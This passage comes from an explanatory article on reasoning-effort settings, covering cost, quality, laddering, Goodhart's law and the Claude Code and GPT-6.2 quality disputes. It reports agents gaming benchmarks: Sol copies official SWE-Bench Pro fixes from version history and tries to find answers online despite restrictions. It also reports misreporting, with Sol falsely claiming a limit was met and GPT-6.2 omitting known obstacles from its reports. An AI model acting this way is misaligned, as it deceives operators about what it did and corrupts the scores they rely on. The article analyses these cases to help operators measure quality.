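| 0.00002 | 3,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | $1 |
| 0.000002 | 10,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | $10 |

If the developer labels each training problem with an effort level and applies that level's weight to the length penalty, the model learns to adjust its length to the label. A customer who picks a level therefore also picks the trade-off between errors and length that the developer set for it.

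According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of the V4 models' three reasoning modes had its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning. The context window is the most text the model can handle at once, so a smaller one cuts responses off sooner.

The later V4.1-Flash takes a number as its effort setting. DeepSeek trained it on only a few levels, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that values in between produce intermediate lengths. Accuracy on reasoning and software tasks rises with effort, mostly in the low to middle range. DeepSeek offers customers the values 50, 75 and 100 as low, high and max. Because the lowest preset is halfway up the scale, customers cannot reach the cheapest part of the frontier with these presets.

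Inkling, an open model with a trillion parameters according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), accepts any effort value from 0 up to but not including 1. Its presets run from 0 for "none" through 0.3 for "low" to 0.99 for "xhigh", and the default is 0.9. Thinking Machines warns in *Thinking effort* that a larger value generally encourages more reasoning but does not guarantee a longer or more accurate answer on any one query. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that Kimi K3, another open model, has effort levels but no setting without reasoning. They also found that a model's top level can cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest on tasks that every level solves.

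Effort names and numbers are not comparable between models. "Low" is 50 on a scale of 100 for V4.1-Flash and 0.3 on a scale of 1 for Inkling, and neither figure gives the penalty weight or the price of an error. Thinking Machines advises developers to try a range of effort values on their own task before creating training data.

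## What does changing a model's effort setting do to cost and quality?

Most operators buy access to a model that another company trained, so they cannot change its length penalty. Its effort setting lets them choose among operating points that the developer built in.

### What the setting controls

Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, a model reasons less and makes fewer tool calls, so an agent may take fewer and shorter rounds. OpenAI also offers "none", which switches reasoning off, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

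Effort levels and their defaults can change even between versions of one company's model. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium where earlier Opus models defaulted to high. Both companies advise operators to test several levels on their own tasks and to use xhigh only where the tests show a gain.

### Eight models at every level

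Sun and colleagues ran the same tasks at each effort level on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The exception was the max effort level, which was too expensive to test on the four proprietary models.

Two of the benchmarks need only a single call. AIME 2026 has 30 competition problems, which each model attempted ten times per effort level, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts each. The other two test agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt per task at each level.

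GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was:

| Effort | AIME | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 82.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Low | 96.7% | 91.0% | 76.4% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 97.7% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 72.7% | 56.8% |
| High | 99.7% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Xhigh | 99.7% | 93.1% | 82.0% | 77.3% | 59.1% |

The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro stops agents from looking up the official solution. Sol had little left to gain above low effort on AIME and GPQA. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, gained much more, with its AIME score rising from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh.

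### Tasks lost on the way up

On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved five new tasks at xhigh effort but lost eight it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. A model can also lose tasks when its total rises. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium than at low, yet failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

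These losses do not show that extra effort does harm. An agent that solves a task half the time will often pass one run and fail the next at the same setting. If high and xhigh were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance 58% of the time.

Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four published runs per level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up, and Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and xhigh. But they found that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. So a model may fail at a higher level on a task it would have solved at a lower one, and near the top of the scale the average gain may be zero. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, another comparison of agents, accuracy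 was lower at higher effort in most runs.

### What easy tasks cost

The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not improve the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and because each call resends the history, input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Sol's cost on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5-fold, while the largest increase across all models and benchmarks was 42-fold. On DeepSWE, the average cost of such tasks rose with each increase in effort for all five models.

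Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. With effort set to none, Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low, and cost 4.6 times as much. Its input cost rose from 0.2 to 2.6 cents. When a task takes a single call, switching reasoning off adds no extra calls, but accuracy can fall sharply. Terra solved 7.3% of AIME problems at none and 89.7% at low.

### Looking up the answer

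Higher effort also changes how agents work. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's version history, which can contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task with reasoning off, it wrote a repair in 15 calls for $0.19. At xhigh, it also wrote a repair, but then found the official one, copied it over its own and confirmed that the two files matched. That run cost $1.00. The benchmark scored both runs as solved.

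Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked it. Its solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its rate at low. Averaged over the eight models, the gain from the lowest reasoning level to the highest shrank from 26 points to 8. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because the benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, and expensive runs are more common at high effort.

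Agents also checked their own work more at high effort. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Much of the extra checking therefore didn't change whether the agent passed. But these two groups exclude every task whose outcome changed, so they can't be used to measure how often checking helped.

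### Why a level may not be on the frontier

Sun and colleagues describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier on computation than to a budget that adapts to difficulty. OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Both can be true, since a model can use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones and still use several times more on both when effort rises. The tasks solved at every effort level are mostly easy, so we can't tell from them whether the multiplier is the same for hard tasks.

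Suppose that 90% of a service's queries are easy, and that the model always solves them, using 1,000 tokens at low effort. It solves 40% of the hard ones with 4,000 tokens and 70% with 16,000. High effort multiplies all token use by four:

| Setting | Average tokens | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Low for everything | 1,300 | 94% |
| High for everything | 5,200 | 97% |
| High for hard queries only | 2,500 | 97% |

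Using high effort for every query is off the frontier, because the last row reaches the same accuracy with half the tokens. At $20 per million tokens, switching every query from low to high effort is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $2.60, while switching only the hard queries is worthwhile once an error costs more than $0.80. An operator who maximises a weighted reward to choose one effort level for all queries gets the best of the available levels, but cannot select the last row's policy, which varies effort by query.

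A higher effort level can also produce worse results than a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved fewer tasks at xhigh than at high, so no price of error would justify xhigh there unless it was also cheaper or faster. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in an organisation, only six of 20 combinations of model and effort were on the cost frontier.

Raising the effort setting still improved scores for some models in that test. Between the low and highest levels, Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5. Runs at higher effort used up to 56.9 times as many reasoning tokens and 3.8 times as many turns, and the models whose reasoning token use grew most gained the most points.

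Web research gave a different result in FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, which covers older models on more than 150 tasks. GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% at low effort to 48.1% at high effort, while its cost rose from $0.25 to $0.39 per task. The 1.5-point drop, which FutureSearch reports as 3 points, is small enough to be chance. Claude 4.6 Opus was the only one of four models to gain noticeably, rising from 53.1% to 55.0% with an extra $0.31 and five minutes per task. If the score is the share of tasks solved, each error avoided required $16 in tokens and 4.4 hours of waiting.

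FutureSearch suggests that finding information limits this kind of work more than reasoning does, so results from coding or mathematics may not apply to it.

### Effort as a credence good

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines a credence good as one where an expert seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. Overtreatment is a larger repair than the buyer needs, such as a mechanic replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment. The car runs either way, so the owner cannot tell that the larger repair was unnecessary. Undertreatment is a repair too small to fix the problem, and overcharging is billing for a larger repair than the mechanic carried out.

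Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is also a credence good, because a successful run doesn't show whether a cheaper effort level would have solved the task too.

The comparison is imperfect, because the customer picks the effort level and the seller makes no diagnosis. An operator can also run the same task at two effort levels, which a car owner can't do. Sun and colleagues' whole study cost about $14,000, and an operator testing one model on a few hundred tasks would usually pay much less.

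Overcharging is harder to detect, because providers bill for reasoning that customers cannot read. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated that in the most permissive setting they studied, a dishonest provider could inflate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. That would turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. Even when the customer could read the reasoning, the provider could overstate its length by about 51%. These calculations are not evidence that any provider does this.

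According to Anthropic, setting Sonnet 5 to high should have the same effect as leaving the setting out, because high is its default. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, compared the two on the AIME 2026 problems with five calls per problem. Setting high explicitly cost about one cent more per call, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents, and 13% more per correct answer. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Moon's test is older than Anthropic's current documentation, and the behaviour may have changed in between.

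### Choosing a level for each task

To estimate how much an operator could gain by varying effort, Sun and colleagues calculated the results of an oracle router. For each task, it picks the cheapest level whose recorded run succeeded, or the cheapest level overall if every run failed. No real router can do this, because it requires knowing the outcomes in advance. The oracle also benefits from luck on the agent benchmarks, where each level had only one run per task. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each task at each of five levels, the oracle would solve 97% of tasks.

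Sun and colleagues also tested self-routing, in which the model reads the task description and names the lowest effort level it predicts will succeed. This did not consistently beat choosing levels at random. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3's choices matched random selection's 79.5% success rate and saved 3.1% of the cost.

Their more successful method, which they call naïve laddering, starts at the lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, the agent starts again at the highest level, and the operator pays for both attempts. If low effort costs c_L per task, top effort costs c_H, and low effort succeeds with probability p, the average cost is roughly

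c_L + (1 − p)·c_H.

Laddering is cheaper than always using top effort when c_L is less than p·c_H. The actual saving is usually smaller than this implies, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be expensive at top effort too.

Laddering cut the median bill by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, compared with always using the top effort level. Sun and colleagues also report that its success rate matched or exceeded that of top effort for every model on every benchmark. On the agent benchmarks, laddering could not score below top effort, because they reconstructed it from the recorded runs and counted a task as solved if either the low or the top run solved it. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%.

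Top effort is also an easy baseline to beat. Sol solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort than at xhigh, and Terra solved the same number at both settings.

### Adding the user's time

The API bill leaves out the time that people spend waiting. Sun and colleagues add it with

C_full = C_API + w·N_out / (3600·r),

where N_out is the number of tokens the model writes, including reasoning, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage. They set w to $33.54, the mean US wage in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). This is a price of latency of 0.93 cents per second, close to the one cent used in the four-configuration example.

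Waiting then made up between 58% and 98% of the full cost of the agent tasks that every level solved. Sol's $1.24 for a SWE-Bench Pro task at xhigh became $4.62. The table shows how laddering's cost on Terminal-Bench compared with always using the top level:

| Model | API bill | Bill plus waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
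| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Laddering, which starts at low effort and escalates if needed, raised the median cost by 1.7% when only the bill was counted. When the cost of waiting was included, it lowered the median by 11.6% and replaced top effort as the cheaper policy for Luna. For DeepSeek, laddering cost 88% more than top effort. That is possible only if a low-effort attempt costs at least 88% as much as a top-effort one, so starting low could save little.

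The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it can overstate the cost of waiting. For an overnight job, that cost is close to zero and the first column applies. Using the median US wage of $24.51 instead of the mean would also lower the estimate. However, the formula underestimates the wait itself because it omits queues, tool time and the time the model takes to read its input.

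An operator who values an hour at $33.54 could also use fast mode, which at its top speed would cut the full cost of Sol's task from $4.62 to about $3.83.

### What a second attempt is worth

Laddering allows two attempts and fixed top effort only one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra try. Sun and colleagues tested this on the DeepSWE runs by comparing three policies, each with one retry after a failure. The last two columns divide the extra cost of each policy by the errors it avoids, leaving out waiting time:

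| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top | Price per error avoided by a top retry | Price per further error avoided by starting at top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.51 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $3.60 | $9.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $15 | $16 |
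| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $12 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $47 | $127 |

The top level is xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, which started at high and retried at max. Laddering was more accurate than two low attempts for every model, so the higher level improved accuracy beyond what a second attempt alone did. Two attempts at the top level were more accurate still, and with Luna they cost 87 cents per additional error avoided. With Sol, they are justified only if avoiding an error is worth more than $73 to the operator.

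Retrying at low effort can also be worthwhile before raising the effort setting. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a locally run model attempted 225 coding exercises, and each later try covered only the exercises still unsolved. With reasoning off, the success rate fell from 60.0% on the second try to 20.0% on the fourth. Turning reasoning on raised it to 46.4% on the fifth. Of the 22 exercises solved after the fourth try, the model solved 20 with reasoning on, and a second model solved the other two. Only 11% of all attempts used reasoning.

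On some Claude models, changing the effort level for the whole request partway through a conversation can invalidate the cache, which makes the next call much more expensive. Switching to fast mode has the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way to change the level mid-conversation that keeps the cache.

### The check that laddering needs

These results all assume a check that catches every wrong answer. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved about 68 of 88 tasks at low effort, and retries at xhigh added about ten. A check that missed half the failures would trigger only half the retries, so success would drop from 88.6% to about 83%, the same as running everything at xhigh. A check that rejects correct answers wastes money on retries and may replace a good answer with a bad one.

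The agent's own checks are a poor substitute for external ones. On one Terminal-Bench task, Sol at its highest effort level reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's verifier found that it did not, while the low-effort run passed. Software teams often have tests to use as an external check, but an operator who answers customer questions or writes reports usually has none and must choose a fixed effort level from a sweep.

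## What goes wrong when the measured quality leaves something out?

The tests an agent uses to decide when to retry often also supply the quality score in the reward. If these tests miss errors, every configuration looks more accurate than it is, and the accuracy of cheap, error-prone ones is overestimated the most.

### When the tests miss errors evenly

Let e(x) be the true error rate of configuration x, and suppose that the tests catch a share s of errors, the same share for every configuration. The operator then measures an error rate of s·e(x). If P is the price of an error and waiting is free, the measured sum in dollars is

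−C(x) − P·s·e(x).

This equals the true sum for an operator whose price of error is s·P. The cost weight λ_C is 1/P, so the effective weight becomes λ_C/s. Tests that catch half of all errors therefore have the same effect as doubling the cost weight.

Take B and D from the four-configuration example, with errors that cost $2.50 each and tests that catch half of them:

| | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per query | $0.03 | $0.20 |
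| True error rate | 20% | 10% |
| True cost per query, including errors | $0.53 | $0.45 |
| Measured error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Measured cost per query, including errors | $0.28 | $0.325 |

D is 8 cents a query better than B, although B looks 4.5 cents better when the calculation uses measured quality. An operator with 100,000 queries a month who switches from D to B cuts the monthly bill by $17,000, but the switch also adds 10,000 errors that cost $25,000. The business ends up $8,000 a month worse off, where the calculation with measured quality predicted a gain of $4,500.

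If the score missed half the errors, the operator would not pick D until the price of an error reached $3.40 instead of $1.70. At a price of $2.50, the tests would have to catch at least 68% of errors for the operator to pick D, which is the right choice at that price.

False alarms have a similar effect. If the tests also reject a share f of correct answers, the measured error rate is f + (s − f)·e(x), and the effective price of an error is (s − f)·P. For a judge model that catches 80% of errors but rejects 20% of correct answers, s − f is 0.6, so this operator would also choose B.

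An operator who knows s, the share of errors that the tests catch, can correct for the missed errors by dividing the price of an error by s. If s is one half, the operator enters $5 instead of $2.50. Estimating s requires someone to check answers that passed. If the tests reject 100 of 1,000 answers and a reviewer finds another 100 errors among the remaining 900, s is one half.

A fixed cost budget avoids the problem, because the configuration with the highest measured quality within the limit also has the highest true quality. A quality floor can still be met by a configuration whose true quality is below it. Configuration A solves 70% of tasks, but its measured quality is 85% if half its errors go uncounted. It would meet a floor of 85% at one cent per task, and a dual update would not raise the weight on quality, because it uses the same measured figures.

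### When the misses are uneven

Tests rarely miss the same share of errors for every option. Suppose B often writes fixes that pass the tests but break something else, so the tests catch only 25% of its errors, compared with 80% of D's. B's measured error rate is then 5% and D's is 8%. B looks both cheaper and more accurate, so D drops off the measured frontier.

Changing the weight cannot fix this, because B's measured lead is 17 cents plus 3% of the price of an error, and a higher price only widens it. With a budget of 20 cents, the operator would choose B, and a floor of 93% on measured quality would exclude D. The operator has to measure the errors that the tests miss.

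The same happens whenever quality has a part that nobody scores. Any change that reduces only that part and saves money raises the measured sum, whatever the weight. An agent might save two cents a run by not restating the task, and another two by no longer checking files that the benchmark never opens. Both changes leave the score unchanged, so an optimiser accepts both, although the second does harm.

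### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Writing about the money supply in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of a human judge because repeated human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained other reward models to imitate its ratings, then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

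When they optimised by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the judge's score followed

d·(α − β·d),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger imitation models and more training data reduced the loss. A penalty on moving away from the original model did not give a better true score at a given distance, so it had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

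Choosing among four measured configurations applies little pressure to a score. A search over thousands of agent teams, or training a model on the reward, applies far more, so a score that is good enough for a short list may fail there. The study had no cost term, though, and its judge was itself a model, so its curves can't tell an operator how much optimisation is safe. (Reward collapse in length-penalty training is a different fault, because there the measured accuracy falls too.)

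### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding tool Claude Code that were meant to save time or tokens. All three lowered quality in ways that its tests missed at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Shorter waits |
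| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Less verbose output |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high. For some users, it reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the longest waits and made usage limits last longer. Anthropic therefore made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog inside the program.

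Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. After further complaints, it reversed the change and called it "the wrong tradeoff". According to the news site VentureBeat, the changelog entry for 7 April lists a higher default effort for Team and Enterprise accounts and for customers who connect through an API key or a cloud provider. Individual subscribers are not on that list, so they may have waited longer. Anthropic's later account gives the default for all users as high or xhigh.

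The second change concerned the cache. After an hour without activity, Claude Code has to send the whole history again at the uncached price. For a session of 900,000 tokens, that would cost $3.60 at Opus 5.5's list prices, compared with 18 cents from the cache. Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug removed it on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The removals also caused more cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits faster. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

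The length limit was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code sends with each request, told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line.

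A 3% drop is small enough to miss, but it can cost more than the limit saves. Suppose the limit makes an agent write a fifth less in the invented 40-round session on Opus 5.5. That saves about 11 cents, including the savings on rereading. If the 3% drop means three more failures per 100 tasks, the limit is worthwhile only when a failed task costs less than about $3.80.

### What the averages hid

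Anthropic's tests did show a small average loss at medium effort, but a loss that is small on average can be large for some users. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and lose nothing at medium effort, while the other 10% are hard and fail 10 percentage points more often. The average loss is one point. If a failure costs $1 on an easy task and $50 on a hard one, the average across all tasks is $5.90, and an operator who multiplies the two averages estimates the loss at 6 cents a task. The true figure is 50 cents, because all the extra failures are on hard tasks. Someone who does only hard tasks loses an average of $5 on each. The price of error in the reward should therefore be the mean cost of the errors a change would add.

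Most users kept medium effort, and it probably suited many of them. But people often keep a default without comparing it with anything, so their keeping it is weak evidence that it suited them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that some users could not change the default at the time, namely those on the Pro versions of the Claude desktop program and of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work.

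Anthropic's tools and staff also missed much of what customers saw. Some staff used internal test versions, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from them. Each change affected different users at different times, so early complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

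The company has promised several remedies:

- More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and staff will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might lower intelligence will go out gradually, with a waiting period first.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a later test, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it had that context.

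The broader evaluations would probably have prevented the length limit. A gradual release protects better against a bad default, because users noticed the loss that looked small in the tests. It works only if the company treats complaints as evidence.

### Was computing capacity the reason?

Many users suspected, with some reason, that Anthropic had lowered effort to save computing power. The company had suffered outages, and on 26 March it began using up subscribers' five-hour session limits faster at peak times, saying this was to manage demand. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic estimated about 7% of users would reach a limit they would not have reached before.

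Anthropic told Axios that the lower default had nothing to do with compute constraints or with Mythos, the larger model it was testing (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*). It also told Nolan (2026) that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry" (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Its explanation for the lower default shifted in emphasis. In April, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that users had complained about token use, while the company's later account puts waiting time first.

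Outsiders can't separate these motives, because lower effort shortens the wait, stretches usage limits and frees processors at once. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so Anthropic keeps the savings on their tokens. By contrast, customers who pay per token spend less with Anthropic when effort is lower, and the April changelog implies that they had the medium default too. But a company short of processors could still use the freed capacity to serve other customers. Anthropic restored high effort while demand was still growing, which is some evidence against rationing as the main reason.

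The conflict of interest exists whatever the motive was. When a provider runs short of processors, its shadow price of computation rises and a lower effort level becomes optimal for it, even though errors cost its customers as much as before. A customer who relies on the default effort level accepts the provider's weights on quality, token cost and latency.

OpenAI has also changed defaults in ways that hurt its customers. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that the company quietly removed ChatGPT's router for free users and those on the $5 plan, so their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, unless they chose otherwise. OpenAI had also added a button that cuts the model's reasoning short, which The Decoder thinks makes sense only as a way to raise engagement figures. Those figures fall when users give up waiting, but not when users are satisfied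 with a wrong answer.

### What users measured for themselves

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude Code's reasoning had become shallower since February, that it stopped too early more often, and that it had begun to edit code before reading enough of it. Cherny replied that a display change on 12 February had hidden the reasoning without reducing it, which would have distorted her estimate of depth.

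His objection does not explain why the agent used its tools differently. However, the decline she found began before the default changed on 4 March. Another possible cause is a setting Anthropic introduced on 9 February that lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, but she filed her report on 2 April, two weeks before the length limit existed.

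Other figures were weaker evidence of declining quality. BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark for made-up answers. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run covered six tasks and the later one 30, and that the score on the shared tasks fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The security firm Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Nolan cites this as a sign of decline, but the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, which suggests almost no change.

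The independent developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" caused by the software around the models rather than the models themselves. The users were right that quality had fallen, although several of their measurements could not have proved it.

### The dispute over GPT-6.2

A similar dispute followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026. This time OpenAI advertised the saving, promising "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

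Lower prices explain only a small part of that. The price of input fell from $10 to $8 per million tokens and the price of output from $50 to $40, a 20% cut in each. If the price of cached input also fell 20% and the mix of tokens stayed the same, the new model must have used at least 58% fewer tokens per task.

Data from Agent Duel, a site where models compete on the same real tasks and developers vote on the results, point the same way. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, the site's developer, micjm (2026), compared each model's token use with its opponents'. Both new models, Sol and Astra, reasoned less relative to opponents than their predecessors had, and wrote less overall. The p-value for the drop in reasoning, the probability of a drop at least that large if nothing had changed, was 0.00013 for Sol and 0.0064 for Astra.

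This is good evidence that the models use fewer tokens, as OpenAI itself says, but it doesn't show why. The post doesn't give effort settings, so a lower default effort setting could produce the same drop as a change in training. Less reasoning also doesn't have to mean worse answers, as Liu and colleagues showed in their length-penalty experiments.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers praised Astra for finding problems that other models missed, but also complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries. One said that days of attempted improvements had left a project performing worse. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the models had changed substantially in the three or four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed this.

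*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports very high benchmark scores but mostly negative feedback from users. Mowshowitz thinks Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the models "very token-efficient" and conceded that the company has more work to do to make them pleasant to use.

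If Mowshowitz is right, the benchmarks leave out an important part of quality. But people who post reviews are not a random sample of users, and although Claude Code's critics turned out to be right, that does not settle this case. Nothing published so far shows that the lower token use caused the complaints.

### Failures that the agent does not report

The one measured result on honesty comes from OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The report does not link this to token use, so it may have another cause.

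An accuracy score does not change when an agent hides its failures instead of reporting them, but the hidden failures can be expensive. Zellinger and Thomson's medical prices are $5 to pass a case to an expert and $333 for an error. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks. If it reports every failure, an expert takes over and the failures cost an average of 50 cents per task. If it hides a fifth of them, 8% of tasks cost $5 and 2% cost $333, for an average of $7.06 per task. Accuracy is 90% either way. An operator whose agents report on their own work therefore needs a separate price for unreported failures.

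### Longer answers that only score better

A gap in the quality score can also make an operator spend too much. If a judge model gives higher marks to longer answers regardless of content, the reward pays for padding. Let the judge add v to the quality score for each extra token, and let a token cost c dollars. Padding then raises the measured sum whenever

v·P > c.

Suppose that 1,000 extra tokens of padding raise the measured score by one percentage point. At a price of $2.50 per error, that point is worth 2.5 cents, while the tokens cost 2 cents at $20 per million. Each further 1,000 tokens adds a net half cent to the objective, so the optimiser keeps adding text until something else stops it. A higher price per error makes this worse. At $333 per error, a bias of about 0.006 points per 1,000 tokens would be enough to justify padding. Zellinger and Thomson's advice to buy the most powerful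 model when errors are expensive therefore depends on a score that does not reward length for its own sake.

Benchmarks graded by tests can also overstate the value of extra spending. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, most of the gain from higher effort came from agents looking up the official solutions. An operator who used those scores to set the effort level would have spent the extra money mostly on copied solutions.

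The Claude Code case also shows this problem to some extent. Users wanted the high default back, but it had caused complaints about frozen screens and heavy token use, which a benchmark of coding ability does not measure. Yet Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems, so not all of the extra text is padding.

The same reward can have both faults. A judge model that misses half of the factual errors and favours long answers will steer an operator towards a cheap model that writes too much. Raising the cost weight would shorten the answers but push the operator towards an even cheaper model. Lowering it would justify a better model but also more padding.

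## How can one tell that a cheaper setting has lost quality?

A quality score is an estimate from a limited number of test tasks, so a real loss can go unnoticed even when the score covers every aspect of quality. Anthropic missed a 3% drop through several weeks of testing. Costs are usually easier to measure, so an operator who moves to a cheaper setting can often prove the saving long before anyone can prove a loss of quality.

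### Why savings show up first

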